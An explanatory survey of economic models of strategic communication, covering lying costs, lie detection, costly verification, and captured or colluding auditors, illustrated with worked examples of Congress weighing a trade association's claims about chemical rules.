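Most lobbyists who mislead a legislator risk losing access rather than being fined. Lupia and McCubbins point out that members of Congress have little time and many groups competing for it, so a group that loses a member's trust may not regain it. Opposing groups add to the risk because they would be glad to expose a false claim. Lupia and McCubbins also note in *Who Controls?* that a legislature's leadership can censure or expel members who deceive their colleagues.

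Bawn observes that reputation disciplines organized groups, which expect to have a stake in future decisions, but not unorganized ones. For example, if access is worth $4 million a year and a group expects to need it for ten years, *t* is about 40 and the threshold is 0.2. If the group will return only once, *t* is 4 and the threshold is 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71.

Exposed lies may also go unpunished. If Congress punishes only half of them, the association's expected loss when caught falls from $40 million to $20 million, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

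Legal penalties may depend on whether a statement was false or on whether it did harm. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, note that perjury laws can punish a literal falsehood without proof that it deceived anyone, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can penalize a company's material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it. Damages awarded at trial, by contrast, typically depend on the losses the statement caused. Only a penalty for falsehood works in the 1994 game, because the verifier reports before the principal decides. An exposed lie there misleads nobody, so an informant penalized only for harm would face a *t* of zero.

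A fallible auditor makes deterrence harder. Suppose the auditor's reports are right 90 per cent of the time. If the association is always honest, Congress is certain that its claims are true and would treat any contradicting report as the auditor's mistake. A lie would then succeed even when the auditor contradicted it, and the association's only loss from lying would be a higher chance of a penalty, 0.9*v* instead of 0.1*v*. Honesty requires 0.8*vt* ≥ *g*, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.31.

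Congress would also have to keep punishing an association that it believed to be telling the truth. It could do this with a law that fined every contradicted statement, but not through loss of reputation, because a contradiction would no longer make anyone think less of the association. When the auditor is fallible, the threat of losing reputation can deter lying only if some informants still lie.

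### Lies that cost more the bigger they are

In the small game, every exposed lie carries the same penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The sender reports a number from 0 to 1, and a false report costs him more the further it is from the truth. Kartik gives three reasons why lying might be costly: an audit may uncover the lie and lead to a penalty, falsifying evidence takes effort, and people dislike lying. A factor *k* scales this cost, and when *k* = 0 the game is cheap talk.

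Suppose the sender wants an action 0.5 above the truth and the cost of a lie is the square of its size (*k* = 1). With cheap talk he could convey nothing. With this cost, Kartik's formulas imply that senders with numbers below about 0.39 each make a different claim, so the receiver can work out the number exactly. All but the sender at 0 exaggerate. A sender at 0.2 claims about 0.53, and one just below 0.39 claims about 0.79. Everyone above 0.39 claims 1, so the receiver learns only that the number is above 0.39.

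The receiver expects the exaggeration and corrects for it, so it does not deceive her. The sender still cannot stop exaggerating, because if he truthfully reported 0.2, she would take his number to be about 0.04. Senders with the highest numbers cannot all separate themselves from those below, because no claim can be higher than 1. Kartik finds that some of them therefore always make the same claim, however large *k* is. A larger *k* shrinks that group, and in the limit reports are almost truthful.

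Penalties can also change whether the principal should delegate. Wouter Dessein showed that when the conflict of interest is small, a principal does better letting the informed party decide than relying on his cheap talk. In the squared-loss version of the model, Kartik calculates that once *k* is at least 1/4, the principal does better to ask the informed party and then decide herself, whatever the size of the conflict.

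Kartik also lets the sender withhold information without penalty. The receiver can then assume the worst, that the number is 0, so no sender gains by withholding. This works because the sender always wants to look higher. The same approach would fail in the small game if a known opponent could decline to comment, because he wants Congress to reject good rules and accept bad ones. He would stay silent about good rules if Congress took silence as a sign of a bad rule, and about bad rules if Congress took it as a sign of a good one.

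With an even prior, this opponent ends up saying nothing about any rule, and at *v* = 0.25 Congress's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Deterring such an opponent therefore requires the power to make him answer. An association that wants every rule passed is easier to handle, since Congress can treat its silence as evidence that the rule is bad.

### When the literal truth is a poor guide

"Better" and "worse" describe exactly what Congress wants to know, but a report that follows an accounting standard or a safety checklist may not. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the report that the rules prescribe equals the sender's information plus noise, and the sender knows both. For example, a job applicant knows his own ability, but his grades reflect it only roughly. The sender gains by raising the receiver's opinion, incurs a lying cost for departing from the prescribed report, and incurs a deception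 cost if the receiver ends up with a wrong belief.

A higher lying cost makes him keep closer to the prescribed report, noise included. He exaggerates less, but the receiver also learns less. Suppose that the sender knows the true state exactly, the noise varies as much as the state does, and the deception cost has a weight of 1. Their equations give these results:

| Weight on the lying cost | Share of the variation in the state that the report explains | Average exaggeration, in standard deviations of the state |
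|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 72% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 9 |

As the lying cost shrinks towards zero, the report reveals everything the sender knows, but his exaggeration and what it costs him grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel think that a sender in that position would probably refuse to communicate if he could. They favour high deception costs with some tolerance for literal untruth. Full revelation is possible because their sender, unlike Kartik's, can always make a higher claim.

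Applying the threshold *g* ÷ (*g* + *t*) to reports on complicated matters requires care, because a high penalty for departing from a checklist may produce reports that match the checklist and omit what the principal needs.

### Detection without a penalty

In Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences*, the receiver's reaction to a lie replaces a fine. The sender again knows a number from 0 to 1, and the receiver detects a lie with probability *p*. If the sender wants an action 0.1 above the truth, a detection probability of 5 per cent is enough for an equilibrium in which he always reports the exact number.

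In this equilibrium the receiver believes unflagged claims. After a flagged claim, she acts as if the number were 1 if the claim was below 0.5, and as if it were 0 otherwise. A truthful sender gets an action 0.1 below his ideal, so he loses 0.1² = 0.01. If a sender at 0.4 claims 0.5, he gets his ideal action 95 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent of the time the receiver chooses 0 and he loses 0.5² = 0.25. His average loss is therefore 0.0125, which is more than he loses by telling the truth. Whatever the sender's number and claim, the average loss from a lie is at least *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 4, where *p* is the 5 per cent chance that a lie is flagged. This is about 0.0119, which is also more than 0.01.

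When the sender wants an action 0.2 above the truth, the detection rate has to be at least 0.20. When the sender wants an action 0.25 above the truth, only a rate of one half or certain detection works.

This kind of deterrence requires the sender's and receiver's interests to partly agree. A sender who wants an action slightly above the truth would lose a lot from an extreme one. The opponent in the small game faces no such loss, because the worst Congress can do after exposing his lie is vote correctly, as it would have done had he told the truth.

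The equilibrium also depends on what the receiver believes after catching a lie that no sender tells in equilibrium. When a claim of 0.5 is flagged, she learns only that the number is not 0.5, yet she concludes that it is 0. The consistency requirement of sequential equilibrium allows this belief. Under passive conjectures, the rule in Lupia and McCubbins's 1998 book, she would keep her prior and choose 0.5. A sender whose number is 0.4 could then claim 0.5 and get his ideal action whether or not she caught him, so full revelation would fail. A real committee that caught a lobbyist in a modest exaggeration would probably infer that the true number was only a little lower, so the result for small detection rates looks fragile.

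In this model, a higher detection rate can make full revelation impossible. When the sender's ideal action is 0.1 above the truth, full revelation is possible at detection rates from about 0.04 to 0.98, fails above that, and becomes possible again at exactly 1. It fails because, when detection is nearly certain, a sender can gain by lying in order to be caught. Suppose that the detection rate is 0.99 and the receiver takes action 1 after flagging a very low claim. When the truth is 0.9, the sender wants an action of exactly 1 and can almost always get it by claiming 0.19. His average loss is 0.01 × 0.81², or about 0.007, compared with 0.01 if he tells the truth.

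She cannot solve this by choosing action 0 after a flagged low claim. A sender who observes 0 could then claim 0.1. He would get his ideal action if she missed the lie, and the same action as for telling the truth if she caught it. If she instead responded with any action above 0.1, that action would be ideal for some other sender, who would lie to bring it about.

Balbuzanov suggests that the receiver might be able to tell an obvious lie from one meant to deceive, and could then respond harshly to the obvious ones. Letting the sender be vague also removes the problem. He can say that his number is "between 0.3 and 1", and she can take the lowest number in the range as the truth. Full revelation is then possible at every detection rate from one half upwards, as long as the sender's ideal is less than 0.25 above the truth.

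## Can better or cheaper verification leave the principal no better informed?

A penalty can make an informant honest if the auditor checks often enough. In Ederer and Min's model, the informant faces no penalty and lies more as detection improves, so over a wide range of detection rates the principal gains nothing from the improvement.

The informant can respond in this way because he has commitment, meaning he can fix a strategy in advance and be held to it. Suppose the trade association wants every chemical rule accepted, good or bad. Before it sees any of them, it decides what share of the bad ones it will praise, and Congress knows that share. It could do this by hiring a laboratory and publishing the test method, since a lenient method passes a predictable share of bad rules. The auditor flags a share *p* of false statements as lies.

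### Lying more as detection improves

Congress thinks that 30 per cent of rules are good, and it accepts a rule when the chance that it is good is at least one half. (Ederer and Min break ties in favour of acceptance, unlike Lupia and McCubbins.) The association praises every good rule. If it also praises a share ℓ of the bad ones, Congress's belief after unflagged praise is

*b* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*)ℓ(1 − *p*)).

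The association wants ℓ to be as large as possible without pushing this belief below one half, so it chooses

ℓ = *b* ÷ ((1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)) = 0.43 ÷ (1 − *p*).

The table applies this to 900 rules, of which 270 are good and 630 are bad.

| Detection rate | Bad rules the association praises | False praise the auditor flags | False praise that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 (43%) | 0 | 270 |
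| 0.25 | 360 (57%) | 90 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 540 (86%) | 270 | 270 |
| 0.57 | 630 (100%) | 360 | 270 |

In every row Congress accepts 540 rules, half of them bad. Its gains and losses cancel, so it does no better than if it rejected everything. It also learns no more as detection improves, because it identifies 360 bad rules in every row and the auditor's flags only replace admissions the association would otherwise have made. These figures agree with Ederer and Min's general formulas, which give an acceptance rate of 0.6 and show the flat stretch ending at a detection rate of 4/7, or about 0.57. If a better detector costs anything, Congress should therefore buy it only if it raises detection above 4/7.

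At a detection rate of 0.57 the association already praises every bad rule, so above that rate it starts to condemn good ones. At 0.8, it praises 600 of the 630 bad rules and condemns 150 of the 270 good ones. The auditor catches 480 of the false praises and 120 of the false condemnations. That leaves 120 good and 120 bad rules with unflagged praise, and 30 of each with unflagged condemnation, so Congress is just willing to accept a rule in either case. It rejects only the 480 rules whose praise the auditor flagged. The association gets 420 rules through, compared with 396 if it had praised everything. Congress averages 0.13 per rule, compared with 0.30 if it knew the facts.

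If rules differ in more than one way, detecting lies can be useless to Congress whatever the detection rate. Suppose some good rules save lives and others save money. The association can describe every life-saving rule as money-saving, every money-saving rule as life-saving, and 270 of the bad rules as one or the other. All its praise is then false, so Congress learns nothing from a flag, even if the auditor flags every lie. Ederer and Min prove that with more than two states of the world, and a choice between accepting and rejecting, neither side's payoff depends on the detection rate. The result assumes that the auditor judges the literal statement, as fact-checkers usually do, and doesn't say what the truth is.

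Ederer and Min begin with the example of Donald Trump, who made false claims more often as fact-checkers paid him more attention. Their model could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that his supporters ignored the fact-checkers.

### What changes when the sender cannot commit

Without commitment, the association would not keep to its plan. Because Congress accepts rules after unflagged praise, the association would praise every bad rule too. At a detection rate of 0.5, Congress's belief that a rule with unflagged praise is good would then be 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.46, and it would stop accepting such rules. The association could then win acceptance only by condemning good rules and hoping that the auditor exposes the lie. Congress would accept the half of the good rules that the auditor flags and no bad ones, so its average payoff would be 0.15 instead of 0.

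Ederer and Min also examine the cases in between, where the association announces a plan that binds it with a known probability and only the association learns whether it is bound. The table gives Congress's average payoff per rule, calculated from their formulas, in the equilibrium the association likes best.

| Detection rate | Plan always binds | Plan binds one time in three | Plan never binds |
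|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the middle column, improving the detector from 0.35 to 0.5 eliminates Congress's gain. At 0.35 the association's praise is slightly too weak to persuade, so the association has to rely on flags that prove rules good. Once detection passes 0.36, unflagged praise is just strong enough to persuade, and the association goes back to praising bad rules. An association with no commitment makes the same switch at 0.57. These drops depend on the players settling on the equilibrium that suits the association, which Congress would have good reason to resist.

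Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas (2018) reach the opposite conclusion to the main model. Their sender cannot commit, knows a number from 0 to 1, and always wants the receiver to choose the highest possible action. The receiver wants her action to match the number, and she detects lies with a fixed probability. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, describe the equilibrium, in which senders with low numbers falsely claim high ones and all others tell the truth.

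Suppose all numbers are equally likely, the sender's gain is proportional to the action, and the detection rate is 0.5. In equilibrium, senders below 0.4 claim numbers above 0.6. When the receiver catches a lie, she knows only that the number is below 0.4, so she chooses 0.2. When an unflagged claim is above 0.6, she allows for undetected liars and chooses 0.6. A sender at 0.4 gets 0.4 by telling the truth and an average of 0.4 by lying, so he is indifferent. A sender at 0.5 strictly prefers the truth, because if his lie were flagged, the receiver would take him for one of the low liars.

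In this example the share of senders who lie is 2(1 − *p*) ÷ (4 − 3*p*). It falls from one half when detection is very weak to 40 per cent at a detection rate of 0.5 and 25 per cent at 0.8. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.059 and then 0.026, so better detection helps her throughout.

Commitment explains most of the difference between the two results, though perhaps not all of it. Dziuda and Salas select their equilibrium with two restrictions on beliefs after unexpected events, and Ederer and Min point out that their own assumptions allow one of these to fail. Which model fits an informant depends on whether anyone can hold him to a reporting rule. A firm that registers its test protocol before testing has some commitment, while a lobbyist talking to a member of Congress has almost none.

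### When the principal pays for each check

So far the auditor has worked at no cost and at a rate set outside the game. Now suppose that Congress decides whether to check a report after hearing it, and pays *m* = 2 for each check. A check always reveals the truth. Half of all rules are good, and Congress gains 10 by accepting a good rule and loses 10 by accepting a bad one. The association wants every rule accepted and cannot commit to a reporting strategy. It gains *g* = 10 from each acceptance and pays *t* = 40 if a check exposes a lie.

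No equilibrium exists in which both sides behave predictably. If the association never lied, Congress would never check, and the association would then lie. If it praised every rule, Congress would check every time, because half the praise would be false and a check would save 5 on average. The association would then tell the truth about bad rules to avoid the penalty. Both sides must therefore randomize, and each will do so only if its options are equally good.

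Let ℓ again be the share of bad rules that the association praises. After praise, the chance that the rule is bad is

(1 − *b*)ℓ ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*)ℓ).

A check saves Congress 10 times this chance and costs 2, so Congress is indifferent when the chance is 0.2. With *b* = 0.5, that requires ℓ = 0.25. For a general loss *L* from accepting a bad rule, the rate is

ℓ = *bm* ÷ ((1 − *b*)(*L* − *m*)).

The association weighs a lie as it did with an outside auditor, so it is indifferent when Congress checks favourable reports at exactly the honesty threshold:

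*g* ÷ (*g* + *t*) = 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2.

When a rule is bad, the association thus lies a quarter of the time, and Congress checks a fifth of favourable reports. The penalty *t* appears only in the formula for checking, and the cost *m* only in the formula for lying. Raising the penalty therefore reduces checking but does not change the rate of lying, while cheaper checks reduce lying.

| Cost of a check | Penalty | Bad rules the association praises | Favourable reports Congress checks | Bad rules Congress accepts | Congress's payoff per rule |
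|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 25% | 20% | 20% | 3.75 |
| 2 | 90 | 25% | 10% | 22.5% | 3.75 |
| 1 | 40 | 11% | 20% | 9% | 4.44 |
| 4 | 40 | 67% | 20% | 53% | 1.67 |

When the penalty rises from 40 to 90, Congress saves on checks exactly what it loses by accepting more bad rules. A legislator who counted only the bad rules that got through would conclude that the larger fine had made things worse. Cheaper checks reduce both what Congress spends on checking and what it loses to bad rules. As *m* approaches zero, its payoff approaches 5, the most it could get with full knowledge.

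The larger penalty fails because Congress cannot bind itself to check. If Congress could commit to checking a fifth of favourable reports whatever it believed, the association would tell the truth, assuming an informant lies only if he strictly gains. Congress would then check a tenth of all rules and get an average payoff of 4.8. With a penalty of 90, it would need to check only a tenth of favourable reports, and its average payoff would be 4.9. Congress would be tempted to break such a commitment, but an auditor with its own budget and a fixed rate of checking can make it on Congress's behalf.

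### Checks that displace an investigation

Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, found nearly the same equilibrium but drew a less reassuring conclusion. In his model, a politician must choose between the status quo and a new policy, and wants to do what the voters prefer. A lobbyist knows what the voters prefer but wants the new policy regardless. Lobbying costs the lobbyist something, but he faces no further penalty if the politician catches him bluffing. The politician can check the lobbyist's claim, or investigate the question himself if nobody has lobbied him.

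Suppose voters prefer the new policy with probability 0.4 and a wrong decision costs the politician 10. Checking the lobbyist's claim and investigating independently each cost the politician 2. The lobbyist spends 2 on lobbying and gains 10 if the politician adopts the policy. If the law bans lobbying, the politician always investigates and never makes a mistake, because keeping the status quo without investigating would cost him 4 on average. If the law allows lobbying, the lobbyist bluffs in a sixth of the cases where voters prefer the status quo, and the politician checks 80 per cent of the lobbyist's claims. The politician's average cost falls from 2 to 1, but he now adopts an unwanted policy 2 per cent of the time.

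The politician gains and the voters lose because he pays the whole cost of an investigation but shares its benefit with them, so he readily swaps an accurate method for a cheaper one. If investigating and checking both cost 4.5, then without lobbying he would not investigate, would always keep the status quo, and would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. Lobbying would reduce this to about 6.5 per cent. So an informant whose claims can be checked helps the voters if the politician would otherwise stay ignorant, and harms them if he would otherwise investigate properly.

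A higher cost of lobbying also leads to more mistakes in Rasmusen's model, because the politician then checks less often. A larger penalty has the same effect on Congress. Rasmusen therefore suggests that if governments allow this kind of lobbying, they should make it cheap and want lobbyists to have a lot at stake, so that politicians do not trust them too much.

### Where the gain from checking comes from

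In Sadakane and Tam's model, as in Dziuda and Salas's, the sender knows a number from 0 to 1 and always wants a higher action. But the receiver now decides, after hearing a claim, whether to pay for a check, which tells her only whether the claim is true. The sender pays no fine and may make vague claims, such as "between 0.3 and 0.4".

When all numbers are equally likely, the best equilibrium for the receiver divides them into three intervals. If a check costs 0.04, the formulas give these:

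- Senders below 0.07 lie, and each claims a precise number above 0.47.
- Senders from 0.07 to 0.47 say truthfully that their number is in that range, and the receiver never checks them.
- Senders above 0.47 truthfully state their exact number, and the receiver checks them at random.

The middle senders could claim more, but a check would expose them, and the receiver would then take them for liars near the bottom. If the sender's gain is proportional to the action, the receiver in this equilibrium checks the highest claims most often. It checks about 71 per cent of claims of 1, although only 4 per cent of them are false, because each of those lies hides a number close to 0.

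Each check is worth exactly what it costs, so the receiver would be no worse off if she skipped any particular one. She gains from checking only because senders with numbers in the middle of the range don't exaggerate when she might check. Some senders must still lie, or she would have no reason to check anyone. For the same reason, she cannot credibly check a sender whom she already expects to have a very high number. If lies were more common, she would learn more from each check but be worse off overall.

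Cheaper checks help this receiver. Her average loss, counting both errors and checks, is 0.083 if she never checks, 0.029 if a check costs 0.04 and about 0.009 if it costs 0.01. A check that revealed the number itself would help her less than one that only flags lies, because a sender caught exaggerating would get the action that honesty would have brought him and so would have no reason to hold back. The receiver would then have to check everyone and would lose 0.04 each time. In the two-state game with an informant who was probably hostile, Congress did better with an auditor who disclosed the facts than with one who only flagged lies. The ranking reverses here because a receiver who sees only a flag has to guess the number, and the action she takes on that guess punishes the liar.

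Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, lets the receiver's cost of checking be private, so the sender doesn't know how likely a check is. Receivers with low costs then gain more from a check than it costs them. Lying persists even as the cost of checking approaches zero. In an example with three possible states, the receiver ends up checking nearly every claim, yet senders in the lowest state still lie every time, because an exposed liar gets the same payoff as if he had told the truth. A count of lies can therefore be a poor measure of whether verification works, because the lies in this limit are frequent but almost harmless.

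### An audit that distorts what it examines

Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2014), in *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?*, study a case in which somebody adjusts a policy because an auditor will look at it, which nobody does in the models above. A party in power learns how much carbon the climate can tolerate, sets a limit on emissions and leaves a statement for its successor. Before setting the next limit, the successor can rely on the statement, look at the policy for free, or investigate the climate directly at a tiny cost.

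The successor never investigates the climate in equilibrium. If the outgoing party were sure the successor would investigate directly, its policy could not influence the successor's beliefs, so it would choose the limit it liked best. But that choice would reveal what the party knew, so the successor could learn the same thing for free by reading the policy and would have no need to investigate.

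So the successor looks at the policy, and the outgoing party exaggerates because it expects this. Suppose the outgoing party always wants emissions 1 unit above the level that the science supports, its successor wants exactly that level, and each party's loss in each period is the square of the distance between emissions and the level it wants. If nobody will look at the policy, the outgoing party sets emissions 1 unit too high. If the successor will look, the outgoing party sets them 2 units too high, because a laxer limit suggests to the successor that the climate can tolerate more. The successor expects this and subtracts 2, so it learns exactly what level the science supports.

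The successor has perfect information and is still worse off. With the audit, it loses 2² = 4 in the first period and nothing in the second. If it had promised not to look, it would have lost 1 in the first period and at most the variance of the unknown level in the second. If that variance is 0.5, the total is at most 1.5 instead of 4. The outgoing party also prefers to go unaudited, since it loses 2 with the audit and at most 1.5 without it. With this variance, the successor commits not to look whenever the disagreement is larger than about 0.41 units.

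The result depends on how the office-holders disagree. Suppose instead that each wants more spending only during their own term, like a manager who enjoys a private jet while in charge but later holds the company's shares. The outgoing manager wants to spend more now and to persuade the successor to spend less later. With these payoffs the two motives cancel exactly, so he spends the right amount and the audit gives the successor her best possible outcome. Anderlini and colleagues think that firms usually resemble this second case and governments the first. They add that a promise not to audit is rarely credible in politics, where it would be most useful.

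### When cheaper checks drive out public information

In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) model a sender who commits to how informative a public report will be and pays more for a more informative one. Each member of the audience reads the report, decides whether to pay to learn the truth, and then accepts or rejects.

Suppose that state legislatures each decide whether to adopt a model rule that is good with probability 0.2. A legislature loses 1 if it adopts a bad rule or rejects a good one, and the legislatures' costs of checking are spread evenly from 0 to 0.83. An association that gains from each adoption studies the rule, and the study lowers the association's payoff by 2.5 times the variance of the beliefs that the study creates. The association does best with a study that clears every good rule and a quarter of the bad ones. After a favourable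 study, legislatures think the rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and 60 per cent of them find it worth checking.

Now suppose cheaper technology reduces the range of checking costs to between 0 and 0.5. Every legislature would check after a favourable study, so a study would win adoptions only for good rules. Those adoptions would not justify the study's price, so the association publishes nothing. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions.

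| | Costs from 0 to 0.83 | Costs from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which the legislature checks | 240 | 400 |
| Decisions in which it ends up certain of the truth | 840 | 400 |
| Mistaken decisions | 80 | 120 |
| Average loss, counting mistakes and checks | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Association's average payoff | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The legislatures check more often but know much less. Their checks cannot make up for the missing study, because a legislature whose belief starts at 0.2 expects to reject the rule anyway, so a check is worth only 0.2 to it. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this can also happen when legislatures demand slightly different amounts of evidence before they accept. Every group is then worse informed and worse off, averaging over the checking costs within the group.

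This loss results from three assumptions: the sender must pay to inform the receiver, it can commit to a study, and a check reveals either everything or nothing. In a 2023 model by Matysková and Montes, informing the receiver costs the sender nothing, and the receiver can buy any amount of further information. There, cheaper information never harms the receiver when there are two states and two actions. Even in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the loss occurs in only some cases. In others, cheaper checks lead the sender to publish more.

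Sharing the results of checks can also leave principals less informed but better off. Suppose two legislatures each think a rule equally likely to be good or bad, and their checking costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.56. If they keep their findings to themselves, 90 per cent check. If each automatically sees what the other finds, only 47 per cent check, and the chance that each legislature learns the truth falls from 90 to 72 per cent. Yet its average loss, including checking costs, falls from 0.28 to 0.20, because the saving on checks exceeds the added loss from mistakes.

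### Why Corollary 1 survives, and where it doesn't

According to Lupia and McCubbins's Corollary 1, a higher verification probability or expected penalty never makes the principal less likely to choose correctly. The result applies when one of these quantities changes and the rest of the game stays fixed. In their model, verification is free, reveals the proposal itself, and occurs with a probability that neither side chooses. The informant chooses his message after he learns the facts, and in the main model chance determines the proposal. Each of the failures above occurs only if at least one of these features changes.

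Commitment alone does not make the corollary fail. If the auditor in Ederer and Min's example disclosed the truth about a random half of the rules, instead of flagging half of the lies, the association would gain nothing by lying more and would keep praising 43 per cent of bad rules. Congress would be right about every audited rule and would average 0.15, compared with 0 with flagging. In the carbon example, the audit does harm only because the outgoing party sets its policy with the audit in mind. The legislatures lose only because the association stops paying for a study, whereas Lupia and McCubbins's informant knows the facts and reports them at no cost.

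The costly-checking example comes closest to contradicting the corollary. When the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the checking rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the expected penalty for a lie rises from 8 to 9. Yet Congress makes the right choice slightly less often, 88.75 per cent of the time instead of 90. The corollary does not cover this case, because the checking rate fell as the penalty rose.

Rasmusen's result does apply within the 1994 game, because the principal there can also pay to investigate. Suppose the small game has an even prior, stakes of 1 and a checking cost of 0.2. If the informant is equally likely to be a friend or an opponent, his report is uninformative, so the principal checks every proposal and is always right. If he is a friend with probability 0.9, she follows him without checking and is right only 90 per cent of the time. Her payoff still rises from 0.3 to 0.4, because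 she no longer pays for checks. A principal who spends her own money is therefore better off with the more trustworthy informant, but a public that relies on her to be right and doesn't share the cost of her checks has reason to prefer the less trustworthy one.

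## What if the verifier is biased, captured or shares the agent's interests?

The verifier in the 1994 game is a chance event that always reveals the truth when it occurs, whereas a real auditor is a person or office with something to gain or lose. Lupia and McCubbins accept that a legislature would have to create its verifier, or that a third party would have to convince it that he has no motive to lie. A large penalty for lying, common knowledge that the verifier and the informant disagree about which policy the principal should choose, or both can remove that motive.

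Each of these depends on further conditions. Suppose a false audit would earn the auditor $1 million, and a later inquiry would uncover it one time in twenty. The penalty would then have to be at least $20 million to deter the auditor, and somebody honest would have to run the inquiry. This raises the same problem about whoever runs it, unless the truth would come out without an inquiry, as it might if the chemical made people ill.

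Known disagreement between the two helps Congress if it knows which of them is its opponent. In the two-state game, someone who opposes a known opponent must be a friend, so Congress can believe him. But suppose Congress knows only that one is a friend and the other an opponent, with even odds on which is which. It then hears one "better" and one "worse" about every rule and stays at its prior. If the trade association is the friend with probability 0.6, Congress should follow it, as it would have done without the rival's report. Disagreement alone does not meet the condition, because one of the two always has a motive to lie.

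### What a captured auditor's word is worth

Suppose an auditor is honest with probability *h* and otherwise confirms whatever the association says. When it reports, it contradicts a share *h* of false messages and no true ones, so it works exactly like a lie flag with a detection rate of *h*. With an undecided Congress and an association that is a friend with probability 0.4, 40 of every 100 rules that the association praises are good, and a confirmation at *h* = 0.5 raises the belief from 0.40 to 0.57. In general, a confirmation multiplies the odds that the association's message is true by

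1 ÷ (1 − *h*).

A contradiction proves the message false, because only an honest auditor ever contradicts the association.

| Chance that the auditor is honest | Belief after confirmed praise | Share of false praise the auditor contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

As with the flag, confirmations can persuade Congress only if *h* is above one third. The corruption model in *Consumers' Complaints, the Nature of Corruption, and Social Welfare* (2013) has a similar threshold. Citizens report corrupt officials to supervisors who may also be corrupt, and in some cases a larger share of honest supervisors raises welfare only once that share passes a critical level.

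An honest auditor can also make mistakes. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, a contradiction divides the odds by 9, however likely the auditor is to be captured, because a captured auditor never contradicts. Confirmations lose most of their value when the auditor may be captured. At *h* = 0.5, a confirmation raises the belief from 0.40 only to 0.54. Congress should therefore give full weight to a suspect auditor's criticism of its patron and discount only its approval.

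That advice fails if the auditor may instead work for the association's enemies. Suppose the auditor never errs by accident and has a 0.5 probability of being honest, a 0.25 probability of being captured by the association, and a 0.25 probability of being captured by an enemy who contradicts everything. Praise is then true with probability 0.18, instead of 0, when the auditor contradicts it, and with probability 0.67 when the auditor confirms it.

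A captured auditor may be able to suppress a report but not falsify one. Suppose the auditor examines half of all cases and, if captured, publishes only findings that support the association. If it is equally likely to be honest or captured (*h* = 0.5), it is silent about 20 of the 40 good rules that the association praised and 45 of the 60 bad ones. Silence therefore lowers the belief that a rule is good from 0.40 to 0.31, while a published confirmation is proof because the auditor cannot falsify it. Silence carries no information when an honest auditor discloses everything it finds, but if Congress suspects suppression, it should count silence against the association.

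Capture also weakens deterrence. The known opponent with $10 million to gain from a lie and $40 million to lose tells the truth if he expects exposure at least 20 per cent of the time. An auditor who examines a quarter of cases and is honest with probability 0.8 just meets that threshold, provided that the association doesn't know whether the auditor is honest.

If the association does know whether the auditor is captured, because it did the capturing, it tells the truth when the auditor is honest and lies when the auditor is captured. The auditor then never contradicts a message, and each message is true with probability 0.8 whether or not the auditor has confirmed it. Congress's payoff falls from 0.5 per rule to 0.3, and Congress cannot detect the problem from the audit record.

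### What it costs to buy an auditor

The chance of capture depends partly on how large a bribe the informant would pay. Once the auditor has found a lie but not yet published its finding, exposure would cost the association $40 million and a cover-up would gain it $10 million, so it would pay up to *g* + *t* = $50 million for the cover-up. If Congress raises the fine to $90 million, the largest bribe rises to $100 million. A heavier penalty for the informant deters lying only if the verifier's own penalty rises too. For example, if one in ten covered-up lies later comes to light, the auditor would have to face a loss of $500 million to offset the original $50 million bribe.

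Paying the auditor a bonus for each exposed lie, which looks like a cheaper remedy, fails at any size of bonus if the auditor and the association can trade favours freely. Together they earn nothing from the truth, $10 million from a lie that the auditor hides, and the bonus minus the $40 million fine from a lie that it exposes. With a bonus below $50 million, they earn more by hiding lies, and with a bigger one, the association gains by lying on purpose so that the auditor can expose the lie and they can share the money.

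Tirole (1985) reached this conclusion about hierarchies in general in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper for a 1986 article. In his main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor inspects a sample and reports to a principal who observes only that the parts arrived. If the principal can see every payment, she pays the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and rewards the worker according to the report. She then does as well as if she had inspected the parts herself.

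Now suppose the worker and the supervisor can make side payments that the employer cannot see. The worker would gain from a favourable report, so they agree on one and split the gain. If she ties the supervisor's pay to the number of faults he reports, they can arrange transfers that undo the incentive. In this example, she gets no information from the supervisor however much she pays him, so she would not hire one.

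The result is extreme because she has no information of her own. If she observes an outcome related to quality, such as how many parts break in use, she can base the supervisor's pay on it, which gives him a reason to press the worker. Tirole also notes that hidden payments do no harm if the supervisor doesn't mind risk and can take on all the gains and losses himself. Both remedies are hard for a legislature to use, because it may learn a rule's effects only years later and cannot make an auditor bear them.

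Collusion seldom involves cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers struggled to get reliable information out of them. Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts. The earlier point that a long relationship raises the penalty for lying applies when the relationship is with the principal, but a long relationship between the auditor and the people it audits can have the opposite effect, because each can return the other's favours later.

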